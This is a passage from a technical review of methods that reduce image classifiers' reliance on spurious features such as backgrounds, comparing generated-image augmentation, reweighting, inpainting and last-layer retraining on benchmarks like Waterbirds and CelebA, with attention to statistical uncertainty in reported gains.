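| SI-Score, size | 55.3% | 63.2% | 55.7% | 61.4% | 61.9% |

The two sets of results differ widely on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. The gain on ImageNet-R is 18 points in one and 3 in the other. A third set, which separates the classes used for fine-tuning from the rest, supports the smaller figure. On ImageNet-R, the fine-tuned network scores 35.5% on the classes used for fine-tuning and 37.0% on the rest, so the overall score of 48.5% reported with the larger gain cannot be an average of the two. Elisha and colleagues also write that the method helps less on artistic images, which fits a 3-point gain better than an 18-point one. The smaller gains are still useful, especially as they are about as large for classes left out of the fine-tuning. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, accuracy rose by about a point.

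The results give less support to the idea that the improvement depends on named parts. Whole-object masks achieve most of it, and removing the term that rewards relevance on the parts lowered ImageNet-A accuracy only from 24.11% to 24.10%, while removing the penalty on relevance elsewhere lowered it to 19.1%. Most of the improvement seems to come from discouraging the use of the background.

The masks also depend on what the language model assigns to each class. Elisha's group deliberately allows helpful context, such as water as evidence for a duck. On Waterbirds, that would reward the network for using the spurious feature.

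### Recent methods that use only real photographs

The 2026 paper by Jo and colleagues proposes POTER, which computes a weight for every training image before the classifier is trained at all. Its reference is a set of validation images that break the correlation, such as waterbirds on land. *Optimal transport* finds the cheapest way to turn one collection of points into another, where the cost of moving a point depends on the distance it travels. Here the points are the features of the images in a pretrained network. The calculation gives each training image a number $f_i$, which is low if the image resembles the reference set and high if it does not. The image's weight is then

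$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. Images are compared only within their class, because a landbird on water might otherwise count as similar to a waterbird on water. After that, a single round of training with these weights is enough.

On Waterbirds, the average weight is 10.19 for a waterbird on land and 0.31 for a landbird on land, where 1 is an equal share. The 56 waterbirds on land therefore get about 12% of the total weight, up from 1.2%. Weights also vary within a group, and a waterbird photographed where water meets land gets more weight than one on open water. A mislabelled landbird stays far from the reference waterbirds, so it gets little weight. This explains why POTER still scored 85.3% on Waterbirds with 30% of the labels flipped.

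With clean labels, POTER scores 90.9% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, the best results in its comparison among methods that use group labels only for validation images. That comparison omits standard last-layer retraining, which scored higher on Waterbirds in 2022, at 92.9%. On CelebA, POTER scores well above the roughly 86% that *DDB* and SAGE reach with generated images, while the methods score about the same on Waterbirds. On MetaShift, image generation still clearly outperforms last-layer retraining, as Yadav's group found.

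Other recent work improves the features a model learns. *SpurCon* (2026) uses a weighted contrastive loss with predicted labels for the spurious feature. It reports higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods on Waterbirds and two medical datasets. On the medical dataset of skin images, a simpler classifier with reweighted groups had higher average accuracy than *SpurCon* but misclassified every image in its worst group.

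Group weights cannot correct for changes within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), which shares three authors with POTER, tested this weakness by changing the mix of species within a Waterbirds minority group between training and testing. Most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. The paper's own method held up because its training accounts for changes within groups as well as between them.

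### The reply that reweighting repeats the same images

Supporters of generated images reply that reweighting the 56 waterbirds on land doesn't add variety to them, and the 15-point gap that group DRO left in that group supports this argument. Nguyen (2022), whose method also uses only real data, agrees in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* that group DRO can overfit to small groups. When Basu's team reduced the minority groups to a few images, group DRO did worse than standard training.

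*Mind the Tail* (2026), a paper on choosing small training sets from larger ones, gives some independent evidence that worst-group accuracy depends on which images are in each group as well as how many. Training on a random selection of Waterbirds images gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%. Matching the group proportions of the paper's own selection raised this to 63.7%. The paper's selection itself, which also seeks variety in what the images show, scored higher still. With the proportions fixed, picking easy images gave 64.0% and picking difficult ones gave 52.2%. All of these images were real photographs, so the results show the value of variety but not whether a generator can supply it.

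The argument is weaker against last-layer retraining. A network with millions of adjustable weights can easily memorise 56 pictures, but this is harder when only 2,048 weights can change and a penalty sets many of them to zero. The features themselves are learned from all 4,795 training images, and most of the information about waterbirds comes from the 1,057 pictures of them on water. Even the network trained without minority images scored 94% on grey backgrounds. It lacked a balanced set for refitting its last layer, and generated images might provide one without retraining anything else, as in SAGE's final step.

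## The objection that generated images carry correlations of their own

A generated image set may be less balanced than intended because the generator does not always produce what was requested. If a request for a waterbird on land produces a duck on a pond, the image adds to the group of waterbirds on water, which was already too large. Even if every image matches its request, generated images may differ from photographs in some consistent way that a classifier can use as a new shortcut. These problems have separate causes, so fixing one does not fix the other.

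### Ducks come with water

Stable Diffusion mostly draws water behind the duck when prompted with "a photo of a duck", and land when prompted with "a photo of a crow". Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, show this with example pictures but do not count how often it happens. Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, report that images of "a duck" almost always include water, and images of "a polar bear" almost always include snow. The generator learned from captioned photographs, which mostly show ducks in their usual habitat, so it acquired much the same correlation that its images are supposed to break.

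Naming a different setting in the prompt does not always produce that setting. When Huberman and colleagues asked for a butterfly in a bee's hive, the butterfly often ended up on a flower. They attribute such failures partly to the order in which a diffusion model builds an image. Early denoising steps settle the layout and background, and later steps add detail but cannot undo the earlier ones. For "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the early steps produced a night sky with a moon. When the researchers started with a prompt for a dog and a bird and switched to the wolf and the bat partway through, the scene stayed in daylight. Their method uses a language model to write these stand-in prompts. For Waterbirds, the method might start with a chicken in a forest and switch to a duck, though the duck would probably keep some of the chicken's outline.

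Parihar and colleagues instead adjust the generator's output a batch at a time. They generated 10,000 pictures of land and water, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart from the generator's internal features. While the generator denoises a batch of bird pictures, this classifier estimates how many will have each background, and the method steers the whole batch towards an even split. This tends to switch the pictures that are easiest to switch, whereas forcing particular pictures to change often distorted them. On faces, the average split between the sexes went from about 63:37 to about 53:47. For birds, the evidence again consists of example pictures.

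Fine-tuning the generator on a biased dataset can add that dataset's correlations to the ones it already has. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained three diffusion models from scratch, each on a different large image collection. A classifier identified the source collection for 77.6% of the generated images, compared with 82.0% of the original images and 33.3% expected from guessing. The generators had therefore reproduced most of what distinguished the collections. Basu's team fine-tuned on each group separately, which prevents the generator from learning the correlation between bird and background, but it can still reproduce any peculiarity of the 56 images of waterbirds on land.

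### What the image models of 2026 get right

Newer models follow unusual prompts better, but still far from perfectly. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,092 scenarios in which a law of nature or society changes, and used a vision-language model to score the resulting pictures from 0 to 1. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 0.93 when the prompt described an ordinary scene and 0.76 when it described a changed law and spelled out what the picture should show. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 fell from 0.90 to 0.74, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 from 0.89 to 0.73, and the openly available FLUX.2 from 0.83 to 0.48.

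Waterbirds requires images such as a duck in a forest, which are much easier to generate than a world in which gravity points sideways. A second test by the same researchers is closer to this task. They prompted ten open models with 113 pairs of things that rarely occur together and a matching common pair for each. The models scored 0.92 to 0.99 on the common pairs and 0.80 to 0.90 on the rare ones. On the changed-law prompts, replacing the name of an object or attribute with a description raised all ten models' scores by 0.01 to 0.09, which suggests that the name itself leads models to add some of the usual scenery.

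Suppose a generator gets the background wrong in 20% of its pictures. Balancing Waterbirds takes 1,001 new waterbirds on land and 3,314 new landbirds on water. At that error rate, 200 of the new waterbirds would appear on water and 663 of the new landbirds on land. Waterbirds would then make up 31% of the pictures with water backgrounds and 17% of those with land backgrounds. Without errors, both figures would be 23%, and in the original training set they are 85% and 1.6%. So even a fairly unreliable generator would remove most of the correlation.

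Checking the pictures can remove much of the rest, as *DDB* does by discarding failed edits. Researchers still check by hand with recent models. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, used Gemini to make pictures such as a diamond-shaped stop sign, and kept a picture only if two people who did not know the intended answer both recognised it. But a check finds only what someone thought to look for. For example, a picture of a duck on a lawn beside a pond passes a check for land, so the checked pictures can still pair ducks with water.

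### "Looks generated" as a cue for "waterbird"

Now suppose the generator makes no such mistakes, and a researcher adds 1,001 generated waterbirds on land to the Waterbirds training set and nothing else. Every generated picture shows a waterbird, compared with 23% of the originals. Consider a classifier that answers "waterbird" if the background is water or the picture looks generated, and "landbird" otherwise:

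| Training pictures | Number | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land, original | 3,498 | Right |
| Waterbird on water, original | 1,057 | Right |
| Waterbird on land, generated | 1,001 | Right |
| Landbird on water, original | 184 | Wrong |
| Waterbird on land, original | 56 | Wrong |

This rule classifies 95.9% of the training pictures correctly without using the bird. No test picture looks generated, so on the test set the rule relies on the background and scores 0% on both minority groups. The account of memorisation from Sagawa's group explains the problem, because a network that follows this rule still has 240 exceptions to memorise, the same number as before the generated pictures were added.

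When both minority groups are filled, 23% of the 4,315 generated images show waterbirds, the same share as among the originals, so looking generated no longer predicts the label by itself. It still predicts the label when combined with the background, because every generated bird on land is a waterbird and every generated bird on water is a landbird. A classifier that predicts the bird type matching the background in original images, and the other type in generated ones, would be right on 97.4% of the enlarged training set. This rule may be harder for a network to learn than one that uses a single cue, which is a reason to avoid filling only one group.

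*From Fake to Real* proves that no choice of added images avoids the problem entirely. Let $Y$ be the label, $B$ the background and $G$ the source of the picture, real or generated. If the original dataset has a correlation like the one in Waterbirds, then for every possible set of added images

$$P(Y \mid B, G) \neq P(Y)$$

Adding generated images does not change the correlation in the originals, where water still goes with waterbirds. Even a perfectly balanced generated set teaches a classifier only that the background is useless in generated images. The theorem matters in practice only if the classifier can tell generated images from originals, and it does not predict how heavily a network will use the difference. The two are probably easy to tell apart on Waterbirds, because the originals have hard edges around the pasted birds and Stable Diffusion's decoder loses fine detail.

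### Inpainted people in photographs

In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether networks pick up such a cue. They trained networks to name the objects in everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, using only those whose captions mention a man or a woman (28,487 for training and 13,487 for testing). Ties in COCO mostly appear with men, so a network can learn to report a tie whenever it detects a man.

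The researchers masked the most prominent person in each photograph and had a diffusion model paint in a man or a woman, guided by the photograph's caption, with the gender word changed where necessary. Everything outside the mask stayed the same, so each scene could appear once with a man and once with a woman. This balances gender against every feature of the surroundings, including unlabelled ones.

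The inpainting model introduces correlations of its own, such as brighter clothes on women. Hirota's group therefore made 30 versions of each picture and ranked them by how well they matched the caption, whether a detector found the same objects as in the original, and how close the colours were. Human judges rated the clothing type and held objects as similar to the original in 57% of the selected pictures, compared with 9% of pictures chosen without filters. For colour, the figures were 46% and 7%. Even after filtering, about half of the generated people differed noticeably from the originals in something besides gender.

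The researchers built two training sets of the same size. The mixed set contains the original photographs plus, for each one, an inpainted version with the other gender. The fully inpainted set contains two inpainted versions of each photograph, with no original people in the masked regions. They measured bias in two ways. First, they hid the people in the test photographs and had the network guess their gender from the scene. The ratio of the more frequent guess to the less frequent one should be 1. The second measure, leakage, is how much more the network's list of objects reveals about gender than the true list does, and it should be 0.

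| Training images | ResNet-50: ratio | ResNet-50: leakage | Swin-T: ratio | Swin-T: leakage | ConvNeXt-B: ratio | ConvNeXt-B: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 6.3 | 13.4 | 4.0 | 14.3 | 4.6 | 18.2 |
| Mixed set | 4.6 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 10.5 | 2.2 | 11.3 |
| Fully inpainted set | 1.1 | 7.5 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 8.2 |

The mixed set and the fully inpainted set are both nominally balanced, but much of the bias persisted with the mixed set. The two sets differ most clearly in the ratio. Leakage improved less, and the sets are nearly tied on it for the ResNet-50. The fully inpainted set lowered average precision by only 0.4 to 0.9 points compared with the original photographs. The sets ranked in the same order on OpenImages, a second photo collection.

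These results alone do not prove that artefacts were responsible, so Hirota and colleagues ran a further test. They took the test photographs, picked a random body part in each, such as a hand, and had the diffusion model repaint it. The people's gender did not change, and there were still 2.3 men for every woman. The table gives the number of men per woman that each model predicted. (ClipCap and BLIP-2 write captions.)

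| Model | Mixed set: untouched photographs | Mixed set: repainted body part | Fully inpainted set: untouched photographs | Fully inpainted set: repainted body part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Swin-T | 3.2 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| ClipCap | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

After training on the mixed set, repainting a hand was often enough to change a model's answer from "man" to "woman". This makes sense if men outnumber women 2.3 to 1 in the training photographs, because 70% of the originals would then show men and 70% of their inpainted counterparts would show women, so traces of inpainting would predict "woman". In the fully inpainted set, these traces occur equally often with both genders and so don't help predict gender. Repainting also shifted the answers of models trained only on original photographs, but by 4% to 16%, compared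 with 22% to 81% for the mixed set.

This is the best available evidence that networks use artefacts, though the cue here predicted gender, which corresponds to the background in Waterbirds. It also supports the simple remedy of processing every group in the same way. When Wang and colleagues built their test of unusual pictures, they did this by regenerating the ordinary pictures with Gemini as well. The drawback is that no picture stays fully real, and the remaining leakage of 7.5 to 8.4 suggests that giving every group the same artefacts does not remove every trace of gender.

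Parihar's group trained a race classifier that is a partial counterexample. Its training set had 10,000 white faces and 1,000 Black faces, to which the researchers added 9,000 generated Black faces, so every generated picture had the same label, as in the first Waterbirds example. Accuracy still rose from 75.8% to 91.0% for Black women and from 70.3% to 90.7% for Black men, but fell by about 2 points for white people. If the test faces were real photographs, the network must have learned something from the generated faces besides how to recognise generated pictures.

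### Training on generated pictures before real ones

*From Fake to Real* proposes training the network on generated and real pictures in separate stages. The first stage uses generated pictures, with the same number in every group, and the second uses the real dataset. All the pictures within a stage come from the same source, so the network cannot use the source to predict the label.

The comparison used two face datasets, CelebA-HQ (with smiling as the label and gender as the spurious feature) and UTKFace, along with SpuCoAnimals. The researchers varied the share of training images that follow the correlation from 90% or 95% up to 99.9%. They compared their two-stage training with two ways of mixing real and generated images, one that fills up the rare groups and one that adds a balanced generated set to the real data. All three methods used the same number of generated images. Two-stage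 training matched or beat both mixtures in worst-group accuracy on every dataset at every correlation strength, and it beat them by more than 10 points on UTKFace at 95%. On the face datasets, the mixtures did worse as the correlation grew stronger, while the two-stage method remained stable.

As the paper acknowledges, the network can relearn the correlation in the second stage because the real data are still biased. The researchers therefore combine this stage with group DRO, resampling or last-layer retraining. Keeping real and generated images in separate stages makes these methods simpler to apply, because mixing the images would double the number of groups to balance. Basu's team limited the risk of relearning by refitting only the final layer on real images.

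The method may improve accuracy for reasons other than avoiding artefacts. A network that trains on real photographs last is also better adapted to real test photographs, which would help even if no network ever used an artefact as a cue. A test like the repainted hands could distinguish the two explanations. The method also does nothing about the generator's own correlations. The method's prompts consist of "A photo of" followed by the spurious feature and the class. If the generator puts water behind a bird that should be on land, the first stage teaches the correlation it was meant to prevent.

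### Spreading the artefacts evenly

Another reply is to accept that edits leave traces and choose the edits so that the traces don't predict the label. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) takes this approach with a method called SPIRE. Its running example is a COCO classifier that found 86.6% of tennis rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2% in photographs without. Covering the people in some of the racket pictures with grey boxes would introduce a new spurious cue, because every picture with a grey box would then contain a racket.

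SPIRE balances the groups and also balances each type of edit between pictures with and without the object. Suppose that, in a set of 200 pictures, 90 show a racket and a person, 10 show only a racket, 10 show only a person, and 90 show neither. From the pictures with both, SPIRE makes 40 copies with a grey box covering the person and 40 with a grey box covering the racket. From the pictures with neither, it makes 40 copies with a racket pasted in and 40 with a person pasted in. Each group then has 90 pictures, and a racket appears in half of the pictures with a grey box and half of those with a pasted object.

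The box alone no longer indicates whether a picture contains a racket, but the box combined with the presence or absence of a person does. Among covered pictures, those with a person never contain a racket and those without one always do. The theorem in *From Fake to Real* predicts this combined cue, so SPIRE reduces the problem without eliminating it.

SPIRE also cannot always balance the traces. If the two objects rarely appear together, it has to add objects to pictures with the label and remove them from pictures without it, so each kind of edit perfectly predicts the label. Yet Plumb and colleagues found that SPIRE still beat five earlier methods in this setting when the correlation was strong. In another task, telling runways from streets, no edit can change the label, so grey boxes predict the label as well as aeroplanes did. Average precision on data without the correlation still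 rose from 48.9% to 83.2%. Both tests used unedited photographs, and the networks evidently gained more from the broken correlation than they lost to the artefacts. It is therefore doubtful how much of SPIRE's success comes from balancing the traces.

On the full COCO dataset, with 29 spurious patterns to correct at once, the gains were small. Average precision on balanced data rose from 46.2% to 47.3%. On UnRel, a collection of objects in odd situations, it rose from 38.9% to 41.3% without further training.

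### Penalising reliance on synthesised pixels

An editing program can record which pixels it changed. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, use that record in training. They start with photographs that an earlier method, ALIA, has edited with a generator to change everything except the object. They subtract the original from the edited picture, and an automatic threshold divides the pixels into changed and unchanged. Let $M$ be 1 on the unchanged pixels and 0 on the changed ones, and let $f_y$ be the network's score for the correct label. The training loss becomes

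$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha \left\| (1 - M) \odot \nabla_{x} f_y(x) \right\|_2^2$$

The gradient $\nabla_x f_y$ measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the score. The second term therefore penalises the network whenever a synthesised pixel affects the score, whether that pixel shows scenery or an artefact. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

On Waterbirds, accuracy averaged over several runs was 62.2% with standard training and 71.4% with ALIA's edited pictures. Adding the penalty while using the same pictures raised it to 80.7%, a large gain of 9.3 points. Nagano and colleagues report overall accuracy, not accuracy by group, so these figures are not comparable with the worst-group results of other methods. The penalty added 0.9 points on iWildCam, a set of camera-trap photographs, and 0.3 points on a task with 200 bird species.

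The position of the mask matters. In a related task, finding birds in pictures, the recorded mask gave 65.1%, compared with 60.5% for a random mask and 61.1% for a penalty on the whole picture. Small errors do little harm, though, since enlarging or shrinking the protected area by 30% lowered Waterbirds accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The penalty works only when the object is real and the surroundings are synthetic. In *DDB*, the synthesised pixels are the bird, so the same formula would train the network to ignore the bird. A picture generated entirely from text has no unchanged pixels to exempt from the penalty. Gradients also measure only the effect of small changes, so a network with a low gradient on the background might still change its answer if the whole background were replaced.

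### Retrieving real pictures from the generator's training set

A generator can draw a waterbird in a forest because it has learned from a vast collection of photographs, which may already include waterbirds in forests. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested whether generated images add anything beyond the images the generator was trained on. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION-2B, a public set of about two billion captioned images. For each of five classification tasks, they built one training set by generating images with Stable Diffusion and another by searching LAION-2B for real images, using captions or CLIP similarity. They filtered both sets in the same way and fine-tuned a CLIP model on each.

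The retrieved pictures did as well as or better than the same number of generated ones on all five tasks. The gap was widest on recognising types of aircraft, where training on 139,000 generated pictures raised CLIP's accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7%, while training on the same number of retrieved ones raised it from 64.9% to 82.7%. Training on generated pictures lowered accuracy on some tasks. The gap remained when Geng and colleagues used other versions of Stable Diffusion, mixed the two kinds of picture, or generated more pictures than they had retrieved. They attribute it partly to artefacts in the generated pictures, such as blurring, and partly to wrong details, which matter when the classes are as similar as two models of aircraft.

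Earlier studies mostly found that generated images were no better as training data than retrieved ones. When a task had few training images, adding retrieved images helped more, even if the generator had been fine-tuned on the task. With the full ImageNet training set, the two did equally well. The exception was a medical task, where a generator adapted to real medical images produced better training data than a search of LAION did, presumably because LAION is a general web collection with few useful medical images.

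None of these comparisons measures reliance on a spurious feature, and rare combinations are the hardest case for retrieval. Aircraft can be found by name alone, but finding waterbirds on land requires captions that mention both the bird and the setting. Geng and colleagues themselves suggest that generators may be most useful for combinations missing from the collection. Retrieved photographs also have the source problem, because the theorem in *From Fake to Real* applies to any second source that a classifier can recognise. An ordinary photograph of a duck in a wood looks quite unlike the cut-out birds of Waterbirds, and if all such photographs went into one group, their ordinary appearance would become the cue.

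## How much of the improvement comes from the generated images

Methods that generate images usually change three things at once. First, they add new images. Second, they change how much each group counts in training, by balancing the groups, weighting some losses more heavily or retraining the last layer. Third, they use prior knowledge of the spurious feature, through group labels, prompts that name the right backgrounds, or judgements on individual images. If worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds then rises from 73% to 90%, any of these changes could be responsible. To find out which, an experiment has to vary one and hold the others fixed.

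### How large a difference has to be

Many of these experiments come down to gaps of one to three percentage points, which can arise by chance. If a classifier is right about a proportion $p$ of all pictures of some kind, its measured accuracy on $n$ of them has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 642 test waterbirds on land and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is 1.2 points. It is 2.7 points for CelebA's 180 blond men at 85% accuracy and 2.8 points for MetaShift's 201 cats at 80%. If researchers tested two classifiers on separate sets of 642 waterbirds, the gap between their accuracies would have a standard error of 1.7 points, so a gap below about 3.3 points could easily be luck.

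In practice everyone uses the same 642 birds, which makes comparisons more precise because good classifiers tend to fail on the same birds. Let $b$ be the number of birds that only the first classifier gets right, and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. The standard error of the gap is about $\sqrt{b+c}\,/\,n$. If $b+c$ is 32, or 5% of the birds, the standard error is 0.9 points, so even on shared birds a gap of less than about 2 points is weak evidence that one classifier is better.

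The "±" figures in results tables measure how much the score changes when researchers train again and test on the same birds, so they leave this error out. Luo and colleagues report 89.5 ± 0.1% for SAGE on Waterbirds, where one bird changes the score by 0.16 points. *DDB* reports 93.0 ± 0.1% but repeats only the final retraining, so its figure also leaves out the variation from generating the images.

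Papers disagree with one another by much more than this. Standard training on Waterbirds scores 65.0% according to Sadiku and colleagues, 70.8% in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, 73.2% according to Luo and colleagues and 74.6% in *DDB*. The training settings can move it much further. With one combination of data augmentation and a strong penalty on large weights, Kirichenko and colleagues got only 24.1% from standard training, yet refitting that network's last layer still gave 88%. Anyone who took the first figure as a baseline could report a gain of 64 points. Final scores are therefore a better guide than gains, but they vary between papers too:

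| Method | Dataset | Lowest figure | Highest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Waterbirds | 89.9% (Luo and colleagues) | 91.6% (Yadav and colleagues) |
| *DDB* | Waterbirds | 88.4% (Yadav and colleagues) | 93.0% (*DDB*) |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced training images | Waterbirds | 81.7% (Ghosh and colleagues) | 90.2% (Jo and colleagues) |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced validation images | CelebA | 62.8% (Luo and colleagues) | 88.3% (Kirichenko and colleagues) |

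The gap for *DDB* amounts to about 30 birds. That is too many for chance differences between test birds, and nobody has explained it.

### Generated training images and generated balanced sets

SAGE uses generated images twice. It adds some to the training set and uses others as the balanced set for retraining the last layer. Luo and colleagues tested each use by itself:

| Procedure | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
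|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training on real images | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| The same, with untargeted generated images added | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| The same, with targeted generated images added | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Real training images, last layer retrained on a generated balanced set | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Real training images, last layer retrained on a real balanced set | 89.7% | 62.8% | 69.5% |
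| Full SAGE | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

The untargeted images come from an unmodified Stable Diffusion model prompted with "a photo of" and the class name. They change little on CelebA and MetaShift and lower the score on Waterbirds, so extra images don't help by themselves. Targeted images add 4.3 to 6.1 points, but they differ from the untargeted ones in more than the choice of rare clusters. They come from a generator fine-tuned on the dataset, so they match its style, and SAGE's sampling rule also favours the smaller class. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these three differences.

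The comparison of training images also uses a single random seed. Across three runs, standard training on Waterbirds has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, which is about the size of the gain from targeted images. The gain appears on all three datasets, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The generated balanced set has a much larger effect. With no generated images in the training set, it raises the score by 15.4 points on Waterbirds, 38.0 on CelebA and 9.2 on MetaShift. Adding generated training images raises the score by another 0.9, 3.1 and 5.7 points, respectively. Generated images therefore help SAGE mainly as a balanced set for fitting one layer on Waterbirds and CelebA, but on MetaShift the training images account for more than a third of the total gain.

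The generated set's apparent lead of almost 20 points over the real one on CelebA comes from a simplified procedure. Luo and colleagues drew one random balanced subset of 728 real images and fitted the layer once, without the repeated draws and the penalty on weights that Kirichenko's group used. With both, real images give 88.3%, more than full SAGE. The result on MetaShift depends on the number of generated images. The generated set that scored 73.4% has 132 images, while the real set has 68. A generated set of 88 images scored 68.5%, slightly less than the real set, and one of 44 images scored 62.6%, less than standard training.

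SAGE finds clusters of similar pictures without group labels, but it doesn't test retraining the last layer on equal numbers of *real* training images from each merged cluster. If that worked as well as using generated images, the improvement would come from the clustering, and the generator would be unnecessary.

### What balance achieves without new images

Ghosh and colleagues' comparison includes a method that discards training images at random until all groups are the same size. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 images, 56 per group. Standard training on these balanced subsets scores 88.9% on Waterbirds and 86.2% on CelebA, within one percentage point of full SAGE on both.

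In a similar test, Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a whole ImageNet-pretrained network only on the balanced validation images (532 for Waterbirds). Worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. A few hundred balanced real images therefore match thousands of generated ones. However, balancing the real images requires group labels, which SAGE does not need, so the generator contributes by providing balance when the groups are unlabelled.

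The ASPIRE paper trains several methods with and without the same generated images. On CelebA, standard training scores 43.4% without them and 50.5% with them, while last-layer retraining scores 80.5% without them and 85.5% with them. Adding the images therefore raises the score by 5 to 7 points, while retraining the last layer raises it by 35 to 37. Refitting the last layer on fresh validation images instead of training images, as Kirichenko and colleagues do, adds about 8 points, compared with 5 from the generated images.

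The images add less to methods that already do well:

| Method | Waterbirds: without | Waterbirds: with | CelebA: without | CelebA: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.4% | 78.7% | 43.4% | 50.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 81.7% | 85.3% | 80.5% | 85.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 90.2% | 81.1% | 85.7% |
| Discarding images to balance the groups | 88.9% | 90.7% | 86.2% | 88.6% |
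| Group DRO | 91.4% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 90.1% |

The generated images remove between 11% and 26% of the remaining errors in every row, which is a fairly steady proportion. The improvement across all rows is better evidence than any single gap. However, the figures for group DRO and *Just Train Twice* without generated images exactly match those other teams had already published, so Ghosh and colleagues probably copied them. If so, part of each gain may come from differences between the teams' training runs.

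Some of the gain doesn't depend on targeting spurious features either. Ghosh's team also tested a generation method that isn't designed to remove them. It raised the score of last-layer retraining on CelebA from 80.5% to 83.4%, more than half the gain from ASPIRE's images. ASPIRE's most impressive result, the 37.5-point gain on Hard ImageNet, applies only to standard training. Standard training reaches 50.1% there with ASPIRE's images, while *Just Train Twice* scores 63.5% without generated images and only 65.2% with ASPIRE's.

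*From Fake to Real* has the cleanest test of whether balancing the generated images matters. It pretrained a network on generated faces before training it on real CelebA-HQ photographs. In one version, the generated faces had the same correlation between smiling and gender as the real ones, and in the other, the groups were equal in size. Averaged over five strengths of the correlation, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% with no generated faces, 69.6% with correlated ones and 82.3% with balanced ones. Correlated faces thus produced nearly half of the gain seen with balanced ones, perhaps because they gave the network more practice at recognising smiles.

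The same paper combined its pretraining with other methods. Averaged over three datasets and all correlation strengths, the generated images added 13 points each to group DRO and resampling (drawing rare groups more often), but only 4 to last-layer retraining, the only one of the three that is given a balanced set of real validation images. Generated images add much less once such a set is available.

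### The same images used in different ways

Basu and colleagues tried several uses for the images from their Clustered DreamBooth generator. Worst-group accuracy was:

| Training images | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only, standard training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 74.3% |
| All real images mixed with balanced generated ones | 77.9% | 48.3% | 74.8% |
| Real and generated mixed so that the total is balanced | 79.1% | 46.7% | 70.4% |
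| Generated only | 87.4% | 83.9% | 66.9% |
| Generated first, then last layer retrained on real | 88.1% | 84.1% | 76.0% |

On CelebA, leaving out all 162,770 real photographs and training only on generated images raises the score from 48.3% to 83.9%. If Basu's team added 3,750 generated images per group to the real photographs, as in their main experiment, the share of men who are blond would rise only from 2% to 7%. This small change cannot be the only reason the mixture scores lower, because the balanced mixture scores no better. The team suspects a mismatch between the real and generated images, which fits the evidence that networks can use generation artefacts as a cue.

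The CelebA results are similar across the three teams. Adding generated images to the real ones and training in the standard way gives 48.3% in Basu's experiment, 49.8% with SAGE's images and 50.5% with ASPIRE's. The teams' versions with a separate stage in which every group, or every cluster, counts equally score 84.1%, 85.7% and 85.5% respectively. The teams chose and made their images differently, but this seems to have mattered far less than how they trained on them.

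The order of the training stages also matters. On SpuCoAnimals, *From Fake to Real* reports a worst-group accuracy of 30.6% with real images only and 51.2% with generated images only. Training on both sets, one after the other, gives 72.6% when the generated images come first and 59.6% when the same real images come first.

### Two ablations of editing methods

Yadav and colleagues report that group DRO scores 91.6% on Waterbirds without generated images and 89.6% with their generated variants but no contrastive stage. Taken at face value, these figures mean the new backgrounds made group DRO worse. They describe their results as evidence that generated images need a contrastive stage to be effective.

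The setups don't match well enough for that conclusion. The paper doesn't state whether its group DRO figure comes from a new run or from earlier work. The paper's version trains for only six passes through the data, gives all groups equal weight for the first two, and changes the early layers very slowly. With the generated images and the contrastive stage both in place, dropping the equal-weight phase lowers the score from 92.5% to 87.7%, and training all layers at the same speed lowers it to 85.8%. The training set also has 4,756 original images instead of the usual 4,795. The comparison lacks a run of the same fine-tuning procedure on the original images alone.

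The paper's image counts are also odd. Each bird gets two new water backgrounds and two new land backgrounds, so the number of waterbirds on land should grow from 56 to about 2,200. The paper lists 280, exactly five times the original number, and the other three groups also grow exactly fivefold. Perhaps only the table counts each variant under the group of its source picture. If the training code did the same, group DRO used the wrong group for half the generated images, and the 89.6% understates what those images can do. Either way, a gap of 2 points is close to the smallest difference that can be measured with 642 birds.

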